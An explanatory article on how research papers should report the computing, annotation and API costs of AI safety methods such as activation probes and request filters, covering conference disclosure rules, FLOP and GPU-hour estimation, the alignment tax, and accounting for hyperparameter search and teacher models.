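# Reporting the training, annotation and API costs of AI safety methods

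## What a safety method costs, and who needs to know

An AI safety method is a technique for making an AI model safer or for finding out how safe it is. Examples include a classifier that screens users' requests, an audit of a finished model, and a change to how developers train a model. All of these take computing and human work, and many now also take paid queries to a model that another company hosts. A cost statement is the part of a research paper that reports these costs. It can be hard to write because authors could honestly report the same method as costing $50, $5,000 or $8,000, depending on what they count, and different readers need different counts.

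### An invented example

Suppose a university group wants to catch requests for help breaking into computers before a chat model answers them. The group and its figures are fictional, but published systems have much the same parts.

The group collects 10,000 requests and pays people to label each one harmful or harmless. At one minute a request and $30 an hour, the labelling takes 167 hours and costs $5,000. Annotators make mistakes, so the group also has a stronger language model check every label. Another company hosts that model, and the group reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send queries to another. Providers charge for each token the model takes in or produces. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. If each check uses 600 tokens and a million tokens cost $5, checking all the labels costs $30. The cost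 depends heavily on the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives input prices of $15 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from 2025.

The group then builds a probe, a small classifier that works on another model's activations, which are the numbers that model computes internally as it processes each token. This takes both inference and training. Inference runs a model on some input without changing its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts the weights until the output fits the examples. The group runs inference with the chat model on all 10,000 requests, saves the activations, and trains the probe to tell the harmful requests from the rest.

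Researchers count this arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. A more convenient unit is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor in use for one hour. The group uses 20 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processor, which comes to $50 at $2.50 an hour, the rate Hugging Face uses for its own conversions. GPU-hours mean little without the name of the processor. The experiments in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), a study of how far a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its behaviour, took about 3,000 hours on A100 processors and 2,000 on B200s. Adding these to get 5,000 would treat an hour on the A100, a 2020 chip, as equal to an hour on the much faster B200 from 2024.

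The finished probe fits one checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) of the chat model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on evaluating and serving such models, defines a checkpoint more strictly as the exact model object under test, including its revision or any quantized derivative (a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely). The stricter definition suits probes because even compression changes the activations they receive.

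From then on the probe runs on every request, which adds little cost because the chat model has to compute the activations anyway to answer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes of this kind to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of a service if the checker is about as capable as the model it monitors. Their best probes came close to the accuracy of such checkers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also reports very large savings, on the stated assumption that obtaining the activations adds no cost. That assumption doesn't hold for an outside auditor who can only query the model through an API and would have to run some other model to get any activations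 at all.

Some groups use language models instead of human annotators, which moves spending from labour to computing. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe on more than a million chunks of conversation, all labelled by language models, with several calls for each label. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, observe that human-made data is expensive but needs no computing, while machine-made data is inexpensive but needs computing. They want separate legal thresholds for money and computing so that developers cannot avoid one by shifting to the other. A safety paper also needs to report both figures. Labour makes up 98% of the invented probe's cost, so a paper that gave only its GPU-hours would make it look almost free.

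### Which total a reader needs

The costs so far total $5,080, but that covers only the version that worked. Before that, the group labelled 4,000 requests under instructions it later discarded and used 380 GPU-hours on probes it did not keep.

| Item | Final version only | Everything the group spent |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelling | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| API checks | $30 | $30 |
| H100 time | $50 (20 hours) | $1,000 (400 hours) |
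| Total | $5,080 | $8,030 |

The project cost covers everything the research consumed, including failed and preliminary runs. The reproduction cost is smaller: it is what another group would spend to repeat the reported results. Neither includes the researchers' salaries.

The project cost is the most useful figure for a reviewer at a conference or journal, and some conferences ask authors about it. It shows how much searching went into a result. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, recommend training probes from many random starting points, because the results vary a lot and a developer can pick the better ones. This is sensible, but a reader who sees only the cost of one training run will underestimate the cost of getting a probe that good. A reviewer would also want to know whether the rival method in the paper had a comparable search. The project cost can also explain the limits of the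 evidence. In the study of written reasoning, computing costs limited the experiments to models of at most 31 billion parameters (weights and similar learned numbers), well below the size of the leading models.

A narrow count can leave out relevant costs. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the computing spent on DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model whose outputs helped train it. A probe trained on labels from a large model raises a similar question on a smaller scale, although the probe's developers usually pay for the large model's answers and had no part in building it.

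A group that wants to repeat the work doesn't have to pay for the abandoned probes, but its costs still depend heavily on what the first group releases. If the labelled requests are available, it can retrain the probe for $50, though this would test only the training and not the labels. Otherwise it would have to pay the full $5,080. For bigger studies, the cost determines who can check a result at all. Hugging Face estimates that one full run of PaperBench, a test in which an AI agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Companies, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping runs of the same tests because hardly anyone publishes outputs detailed enough for others to build on.

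A developer deciding whether to adopt the probe mainly needs to know its deployment cost, and has little use for either total. The deployment cost is the cost of putting the method into service and keeping it there, including extra computing on each request, added delay, any new hardware, and the harmless requests that the probe blocks by mistake. Alfano and colleagues measured a 0.6% drop in the text their system produced per second, with 64 simultaneous users and the probe running on one additional GPU. The deployment cost should include both the slowdown and the extra GPU, which matters much more to a laboratory that serves its model from eight GPUs than to a company that already runs thousands. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same kind of figure for filters that guard its Claude models. The first generation added 23.7% to computing costs and raised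 refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, while the next one adds about 1% to computing costs.

These readers also need different units. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. A researcher comparing designs has reason to avoid dollars, because prices fall over time and large companies get better rates, but a buyer cares about dollars and can be misled by a technical measure used in place of price. For example, when Mistral released its Mixtral 8x22B model, it compared models by the number of parameters active at once. By that measure, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B looked about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one hosting company was charging twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B. A paper can serve both kinds of reader by giving the quantities (hours, tokens, named processors)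 along with the prices and their date.

### Costs paid once, at each use, and when the model changes

The deployment cost includes both one-time and recurring costs. A group pays a one-time cost, such as the $5,080 for the probe, to build a method, however often it is then used. A recurring cost comes with each use, such as each request the probe screens or each model an auditor examines. Kapoor and colleagues draw the same distinction between fixed and variable costs, and note that the variable costs of a widely used agent exceed its fixed costs by orders of magnitude. Past some number of uses, a method that is expensive to build and cheap to run therefore costs less in total than one that is cheaper to build but more expensive to run.

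*CARE* (2026), which describes a system that flags possible errors in AI-written summaries of medical documents, reports the costs of setup and use separately. Setting the system up requires summarising, labelling and scoring sample documents, at an API cost of between $0.58 and $113.89 per 100 documents. Using it requires no labels and costs between $0.003 and $0.867 per document, depending mostly on the document's length. Some versions run on the hospital's or researcher's own processors and incur no API charge, but the paper notes that their computing still has a cost.

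Spending on one side can sometimes replace or avoid spending on the other. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. Training on long prompts would have helped, but it raised training costs more than tenfold, so they designed probes that work better on long prompts after training mostly on short ones.

A refresh cost is the cost of rechecking, repairing or retraining a tool when the underlying model changes. An update to the chat model in the example shifts its activations, and the probe may start to miss harmful requests without any visible sign. The group can keep its labels, which were the expensive part, and may need only another $50 of computing and a fresh test. But even a modest refresh adds up for a developer that updates its model every few weeks. The Pythia project, which released language models for research, published 154 checkpoints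 for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in total. Evaluating checkpoints on that scale may cost more than the original training, according to work by Perlitz and colleagues cited by Hugging Face.

### The alignment tax

The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* entry defines an alignment tax as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend), relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The definition includes developers' time, computing and lost performance, so much of the tax is not money. The tax can range from zero, where nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a level where aligning the system would destroy all of its performance.

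Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability, a development tax is the effort and expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time and about three later on, because the team could reuse code and data.

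Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by how much extra computing at inference would recover it. If the safer model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, Leike gives a tax of 40%, but that includes the one answer the model would have written anyway; the extra computing is 30%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* applies the idea to monitoring a model's reasoning. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing. OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

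According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, the researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to get people to pay the tax and making it smaller. Anthropic's cut from 23.7% to about 1% is a clear example of the second approach, and readers can see the progress only because the company published both numbers.

The literature tends to be too confident about how much a high tax deters developers. Leike argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods that are simple to implement and reduce general ability only slightly. Both are arguments from incentives. Leike's one market example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He warns that the products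 also differed in other ways.

Even developers willing to pay for a safety method need to know its cost. If the cost of a filter is not reported, a company cannot tell whether it will add 1% or 24% to its computing bill without first building the filter into its own systems. Missing cost figures also make methods harder to compare, since a method can often become more accurate by spending more. Kapoor and colleagues tested several elaborate coding agents against simple strategies, one of which retried failed problems with gradually more randomness in the model's answers. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than that strategy, and one of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much. The papers that introduced these agents had not reported running cost as a main result.

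It is easy to make the same mistake with safety monitors, because a monitor that consults a large model on every request may be more accurate than a probe and still be the worse choice once cost is counted. Kramár and colleagues included costs in their comparison and found that the best option was a probe that handles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination makes fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

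## What conferences ask authors to disclose, and what papers disclose

Kramár and colleagues voluntarily reported the cost of their monitors. Conferences, where much AI research is published, have been trying since 2019 to make some disclosure routine. Their rules now cover computing hardware fairly well, but they cover human labour less thoroughly and don't specifically address API spending. Many papers don't even describe their hardware.

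### From "Green AI" to the rules of 2026

In 2019 Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni argued in their essay "Green AI" that researchers should judge a method by its efficiency as well as its accuracy. They wanted papers to report the FLOP needed to produce a result and a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model, which would have covered both one-time and recurring costs. Dodge and Smith also co-wrote "Show Your Work", a paper from the same year about reporting how much tuning went into a result.

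NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, mainly to help other researchers repeat results. It asked authors to describe their computing infrastructure. In 2021 the conference replaced it with a broader checklist and asked authors to report the total amount of computing they had used. Authors who had paid participants were also asked for the hourly wage and the total spent on participant pay.

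The NeurIPS checklist for 2026 has 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or N/A to each and add a sentence or two of justification. The organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist, and they publish the answers with accepted papers. Question 8 concerns computing: does the paper give enough information, for each experiment, about the resources needed to reproduce it? Guidelines under the question list what authors should provide. The university group with the invented probe could respond like this:

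| What NeurIPS wants | The invented group's answer |
|---|---|
| Type of hardware, with memory and storage | One H100 with 80 GB of memory, rented from a cloud provider |
| Computing for each run | 20 hours for the final version |
| Estimated total | 20 hours |
| Whether the project used more than the paper reports | Yes |

The last answer tells readers very little, because NeurIPS asks whether the project used more computing but not how much more. The group can follow every guideline while disclosing only 20 of its 400 hours. Question 8 therefore covers the computing part of the reproduction cost, but gives readers only a hint that the project cost was higher.

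The group spent most of its money on labelling, which falls under question 14, on crowdsourcing and research with human subjects. There, NeurIPS asks for the instructions given to participants and for "details about compensation (if any)". The group could answer that it paid $30 an hour without adding that the work took 233 hours and cost $7,000, because NeurIPS no longer explicitly asks for the total in its 2026 checklist. The current wording is mainly about fair pay. NeurIPS requires at least the local minimum wage, but "local" means the data collector's country in the checklist and the region where people do the work in the handbook.

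No question specifically covers API spending. Question 16 covers any important use of language models in the method, but not the number of tokens or the price. Question 8 covers processors, clusters and cloud providers, which suits groups that train their own models much better than groups that query someone else's. Researchers who audit a hosted model from a laptop could spend $20,000 on queries and still answer yes to Question 8 by describing only the laptop.

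Authors may also answer no. The NeurIPS checklist warns that reviewers will view a no unfavorably on the questions about a paper's claims and about reproducibility, but it has no such warning for the question about computing. NeurIPS (2026) reminds reviewers in its handbook that a no is typically not grounds for rejection, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations.

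### Other conferences

CVPR, the main computer vision conference, tried a separate form in 2026. Its guidelines required every submission to include the form, but only the hardware description and a closing declaration were compulsory. Authors did not have to say how long the hardware ran. It is hard to estimate the cost of using eight H100s without knowing whether they ran for an hour or a month.

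CVPR's optional parts are much better. In one, CVPR asks for the computing needed to reproduce the paper's main comparison, with separate entries for training and for inference per 1,000 instances. In another, it asks for the total computing used in development, divided among activities such as training, hyperparameter search (trying out different settings), ablations (removing or changing one part of a method at a time) and failed experiments. An author who completes both parts discloses the computing component of both the reproduction cost and the project cost.

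The form's entries for training and inference also come closer than anything else in these rules to separating one-time from recurring costs. They would work reasonably well for a filter that screens requests, since a company could multiply the inference figure by its own traffic. However, the form has no entries for human labelling, API charges or refresh costs.

CVPR offered efficiency awards to encourage authors to fill in the optional parts. The main measure is computing per percentage point of improvement over a baseline. In the form's worked example, 1,000 hours for an improvement of 58.55% comes to about 17 hours per point. Authors base this figure on the final model and leave out the search that led to it. The invented group's ratio would therefore depend on its 20 final hours, and would be the same if it had spent 4,000 hours searching instead of 380. The committee can consider other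 criteria, but an award based mainly on this ratio could favour groups with enough computing to search for a final model that needs little computing.

NeurIPS has adopted a similar report for 2026, in addition to its checklist. Part of it is optional, and reviewers will not use it.

The conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share their own checklist. In 2025, they used it to ask for the number of parameters in the models used, the total computational budget and the computing infrastructure. They also asked how authors recruited and paid participants, and whether the pay was adequate for where those people live. ICLR and ICML, two other large machine-learning conferences, had lighter rules that year. ICLR encouraged a reproducibility statement and ICML required a statement on the work's wider impact, but neither had an itemised question on computing like the one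 at NeurIPS.

| | Computing | Annotators' pay | API spending | One-time and recurring costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2026 | Hardware, each run, estimated total, whether the project used more | Details of compensation | No question | No separation |
| CVPR form, 2026 | Hardware; optionally hours or FLOP, including failed experiments | No question | No question | Optional entries for training and inference |
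| ACL checklist, 2025 | Model size, total budget, infrastructure | How participants were paid, and whether it was adequate | No question | No separation |

### How authors answer

NeurIPS asks authors who answer yes to a checklist question to point to the relevant section, but not all do. *LSVD* (2026), a paper on making vision-language models more efficient, answers yes to the compute question and adds only that all the details are in the paper. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) refers readers to an appendix that covers GPU and CPU use, execution time and the cluster.

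Even a specific answer can leave readers to work out the total. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could improve on published scientific models. Its checklist answer is "yes", with a reference to the sections describing the hardware and time limits. Each run had eight H200 GPUs for up to 12 hours, or up to 96 GPU-hours. With four agents and 25 tasks, the main experiments could have used 9,600 GPU-hours, but the answer doesn't give this figure.

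Zhong and colleagues also don't say in their answer whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments, though it clearly did. They describe a pilot study on 12 tasks, further runs to measure how much results varied, and a rule of restarting whenever an agent failed to save a usable model. The agents ran on commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which would normally mean a substantial bill for tokens. The authors had no reason to include that bill, since NeurIPS doesn't ask for it.

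Forms with more fields don't necessarily produce more information. One completed CVPR form, attached to a 2026 workshop paper by Lundqvist et al., lists the hardware as a single A100 with 80 GB of memory on a shared academic cluster. The entries for training time, inference, total development and failed experiments are blank. The form still meets the conference's requirements in full, though this is only one example.

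A useful disclosure can be short. For example, a hypothetical group could write, "The reported experiments took 20 H100-hours. The whole project took 400, mostly on probes we did not keep." This adds one number to what NeurIPS requires, and it lets reviewers see that the rest of the project used 19 times as much compute as the reported experiments.

### How many papers disclose their computing

The most detailed survey is by Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They started with 34,828 papers accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, COLM and ACL. They used keywords in titles and abstracts to find the papers on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, and then used GPT-4o mini to extract details of GPU use from the PDFs.

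The survey uses two totals, 5,889 and 6,517. The first counts accepted papers on foundation models. The second is close to 6,502, the sum of those papers and the 613 rejected or withdrawn ICLR papers the researchers also collected.

Few papers disclosed these details. Of the 6,517 papers, 1,096 (16.8%) listed the type of GPU and 1,608 (24.7%) gave what the survey calls storage information. Hao and colleagues also report, without stating which total the percentages refer to, that 16.51% of papers gave the number of GPUs, 24.22% the type, and 12.86% the inference time. The two figures for GPU type conflict. One pair may have the wrong labels, since 16.8% is close to 16.51% and 24.7% is close to 24.22%.

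These percentages are probably too low, because GPT-4o mini missed many disclosures. Two researchers read 312 of the papers and found the number of GPUs in 172, but the model found it in only 116. If it missed the same proportion across all the papers, the share reporting a GPU count would be about 24% instead of 16.51%. However, the 312 papers aren't a random sample, because they came from 229 first authors who volunteered for a survey on computing resources. Those authors may report more than most.

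The survey also shows that published figures can differ from what authors remember using. Hao and colleagues had both a published GPU count and the author's own report for 140 papers:

- For 65 papers (46.4%), the author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated.
- For 21 papers (15.0%), the author reported using fewer.
- For 54 papers (38.6%), the two counts matched.

Some authors explained that they had run experiments that didn't make it into the paper. Others had used several hardware set-ups and reported only the one that supported the most experiments. Both explanations fit the difference between project cost and reproduction cost, so a mismatch doesn't mean the paper was wrong. The comparison is also limited as evidence about cost because it counts processors and not hours. A group that used eight GPUs for a day spent less than one that used four for a week. Some mismatches may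 also come from faulty memories or errors in reading the PDFs.

Two later surveys found more disclosure. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers 13,921 papers on natural language processing, of which 6,900 (49.6%) named a GPU model and 5,360 (38.5%) also gave the number of GPUs. In *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), McGinness, Pagendam and Offner used a language model to read all 5,285 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025. They found that about 40% reported computational cost in some way, but only about 1% mentioned environmental impact.

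The 5,285 NeurIPS papers include theoretical work with no experiments to report, so the figure doesn't measure compliance with the conference's checklist, which was already compulsory. The figure also depends on a model's reading of the papers. McGinness and colleagues tried eight models on 200 papers and chose the smallest of the five that agreed with one another at least 90% of the time. The models' agreement is good evidence that a bigger model would have given similar answers, but they could all be wrong.

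The three surveys differ in field, period and definition of disclosure, so the higher figures don't show that reporting has improved. Hao and colleagues find that conferences with compute requirements tend to have higher reporting rates, as one would expect if requirements work, but those conferences may also differ in other ways. All three surveys measure the easiest kind of disclosure. The survey of language papers counts a paper as a success if it names its GPU, even if it gives no running time, and none of the figures covers labelling costs or API bills.

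### Objections to mandatory disclosure

One objection to these disclosures is the work they require of authors. CVPR estimates that its compulsory sections take five minutes and the main optional section takes another 10 to 15. It accepts estimates based on cloud bills, cluster logs, or training time multiplied by the number of GPUs. This answers the objection for groups that keep records. Reconstructing months of abandoned experiments is much harder, and CVPR acknowledged three weeks before its deadline that some authors might not have time to gather the data. Conferences would make disclosure easier by announcing their questions before the research began, since logging a run as it happens takes very little work.

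Companies may also want to keep the amount of computing they use confidential, because it can reveal the size of a model or how much they are investing in a line of research. CVPR lets authors withhold data for proprietary or competitive reasons if they still submit the form and explain why. It publishes the data only in aggregate and promises to delete the links between forms and papers six months after the conference. These protections should satisfy most companies, but they make the data useless for finding out what a particular method costs. For a safety method, a better compromise would be to let a company withhold its total development cost but expect it to publish the cost of use. Anthropic did roughly this with the filters that guard its Claude models.

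The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may hold the figures against a paper, dismissing inexpensive work as unambitious or marking down expensive work as wasteful or impossible to repeat. CVPR responds by hiding the forms from reviewers. According to Hao and colleagues, the language conferences ACL and EMNLP tell reviewers not to penalise papers for using simpler methods.

There is some evidence that papers that used more computing do better in review. *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), an attendee's newsletter, reports that acceptance at CVPR correlated strongly with the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues found a weaker pattern at ICLR, where rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar. Neither result shows that disclosure caused the difference. CVPR's reviewers couldn't see the forms, and the newsletter attributes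 the correlation to groups with more GPUs being able to run more experiments, which makes them more likely to find something that works.

Hiding the figures suits CVPR's purpose, which is to study how computing is distributed across the field, but it makes less sense when a paper's main claim is that a safety method is cheap. Reviewers can't assess that claim without knowing the costs of the method and competing methods, so authors need to report those figures in the paper, regardless of how the conference handles its forms.

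## Counting compute: which runs belong in the total and how to measure them

Researchers who claim that a safety method takes little compute need to report a figure that readers can compare with other groups' figures. But one group may estimate the number of operations from the size of its model, while another adds up the hours in its cluster's logs. They may also disagree about whether to include, for example, failed runs or the training of a larger model that supplied the labels.

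Regulators have also had to decide which runs to count and how to measure them, because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Regulators' measurement methods work well for research papers, but their choices about what to count are often unsuitable.

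### Estimating FLOP from model size and tokens

For each token a language model processes, most of its parameters take part in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass, in which the model turns its input into an output, therefore takes about 2ND FLOP for a model with N parameters and an input of D tokens. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about twice as much compute, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP in total.

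The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on the AI Act. In one of its examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula needs only two numbers, which authors often publish, and it works for runs that haven't started yet. It also gives the same answer whatever processors a group uses. For some models, though, it is easy to use the wrong N. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only those. DeepSeek (2024) trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 37 billion as N, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

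The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the input gets longer. The European Commission treats it as negligible if a model's parameters far outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its input, a test that practically every language model passes. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission's guidelines cite, has a stricter test based on the model's width (how many values it keeps for each token at each layer). By its formula, attention in a model with a width of 4,096 adds about 10% to the compute at 5,000 tokens and doubles it at 49,000. The omission hardly matters for a filter that reads short requests, but a monitor that reads long transcripts could use much more compute than the 2ND estimate.

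### Recording GPU-hours and converting them to money

GPU-hours come from logs or bills, so they include work that 6ND leaves out, such as crashed runs and time spent waiting for data. The European Commission also has a formula for converting them to FLOP:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the processor's peak speed that a run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 H100-hours. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the run used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

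The 50% utilisation figure is a guess, as utilisation figures often are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models in its data. Peak speed can also cause confusion because it depends on the precision of the arithmetic. An H100 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

A group that only wants to know its costs doesn't need to convert GPU-hours to FLOP, because it pays for a rented processor by the hour, whether or not the processor is busy. However, GPU-hours depend on the group's code as well as the method, so inefficient code can make a cheap method look expensive.

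The two approaches usually give similar answers for large training runs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both, since a large gap can reveal an error or omission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI companies, accepts either approach in its *Issue Brief* but considers the formula more precise. A safety paper should report hours first, because they are closer to what the work cost, and include the FLOP estimate as a check.

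A paper can convert processor hours to money by multiplying them by an hourly price. In 2024, DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Hugging Face used $2.50 for the H100 in 2026. A group that owns its processors can use the going rental rate, provided it says so. The paper should also give the hours and the date of the price.

### A worked check

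Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. They used about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, and report that training took 10 H100-hours for the version based on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The formula gives a much lower figure:

- The training should take 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (65 × 10^6), or about 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP.
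- At 40% of its peak speed, an H100 does about 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP per second.
- The training should therefore take about 7,900 seconds, or 2.2 hours.

The reported time is more than four times as long. If the estimate of 3.1 × 10^18 FLOP is right, the GPU ran at only about 9% of its peak throughput.

Low utilisation probably explains much of this. The group trained on 16 examples at a time, averaging 65 tokens each, and the resulting 1,000 or so tokens per step are too few to keep an H100 busy. Examples in a batch also had to be the same length, so the group padded the shorter ones, which used compute but added nothing to the training. Grouping examples of similar length made training about 30% faster, but some padding would have remained.

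Extra forward passes also added to the time. The group didn't store activations in advance, so it had to run the original model on each text during training to produce them. If those texts totaled another 65 million tokens, the extra passes would take 2ND, or about 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP, which adds only about 45 minutes at 40% of peak. The texts would have to average about 700 tokens per example to account for the whole gap.

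The group also used LoRA, which makes the gap larger. Unlike ordinary training, LoRA keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The backward pass still has to go through the whole model, but it can skip calculating changes to the fixed weights. This reduces the compute from about 6ND to a little over 4ND, or roughly an hour and a half at 40% of peak. If the extra forward passes added another 2ND, the total would be back to about 6ND.

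Karvonen and colleagues also give times for two other models, which allows a further check:

| Model | Estimate at 40% of peak | Reported time | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 hours | 10 H100-hours | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5 hours | 12 H100-hours | 8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19 hours | 90 H200-hours | 9% |

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 for this kind of arithmetic, so the rows are comparable. The formula underestimates the time in each row by nearly the same factor, so it still correctly predicts that the Llama version would take about nine times as long as the Qwen version. This makes it more reliable for comparing two runs of the same code than for predicting a bill.

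At $2.50 an hour, the difference between 2.2 hours and 10 is less than $20, but the discrepancy matters more when comparing methods. If researchers estimate their own method's cost with 6ND and another method's cost from published GPU-hours, their own could look four or five times cheaper even if the two cost the same.

### Failed runs and the search for good settings

The 10 hours cover a single training run. Karvonen and colleagues also tried six learning rates (settings for how much the weights change at each step) on the Gemma version. At 12 hours a run, six runs on the full data would take 72 H100-hours. They also repeated the search on a smaller dataset. The paper describes the search but doesn't give its cost. The search belongs in the project cost, along with crashed runs and abandoned ideas.

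Readers need to know about the search for another reason: the best of many attempts will usually look better than the best of a few. *Show Your Work* (2019), by Dodge, Card and colleagues, offers a way to report this. Authors take the scores from all the settings they tried and calculate the best score they would expect after n trials:

E[best of n] = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n)

Here V is the score from one trial, and the sum runs over every observed score v. P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n are at most v, which has probability P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n are below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v.

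Suppose the invented group trains five probes with random settings, and they catch 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of harmful requests. Five versions of a rival method catch 82%, 83%, 83%, 83% and 84%. The formula gives these expected best scores:

| Number of trials | Group's probe | Rival method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 87.9% | 83.7% |

A company that could afford only one training run would do better with the rival method, but a paper that reported only the best scores, 90% and 84%, would make the probe look clearly better.

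The same thing happens with real methods. *Show Your Work* compares two ways of classifying the sentiment of a text, using 50 trials of each. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, had the higher expected score for budgets of fewer than 10 trials, but a neural network did better with larger budgets. In another experiment, the best of three ways to represent words changed as the budget grew from under two hours to 10 days. *Show Your Work* also estimates that one published result would have taken about 18 GPU-days of searching, which the original paper hadn't reported.

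The calculation takes little extra work because it uses scores that the authors already have. It assumes that they chose the settings at random and independently, so it doesn't apply when researchers look at each result before deciding what to try next, as many do. It also can't predict what would happen with more trials than the authors ran. Where the calculation doesn't apply, authors can still report how many trials they ran and how many hours those trials took, for their own method and for each rival.

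### Generated data, teacher models and free models

Many safety methods depend on data that another model produces. For example, a group might ask a language model to write harmful requests to train a filter, or run a chat model on thousands of texts to collect its activations. Generating this data can take much more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 FLOP to train on it, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the total.

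The total should include the compute used to generate data that the group later discarded. The European Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The developer has to count the compute for all 100, because it couldn't have picked the best 10 without generating the rest.

Teacher models are harder to account for. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind identify three uses of compute: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Leaving out the teacher's training can make the total much smaller. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% as much compute to train.

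A safety paper should always include the cost of running the teacher model in its total, whether that cost is measured in GPU-hours or API fees. It should include the cost of training the teacher only if the group trained it for the project. A general-purpose model has many other uses, and a group repeating the work would use the existing teacher rather than train a new one. The paper should still name the teacher and its version, since the method is cheap only if someone else provides a suitable model.

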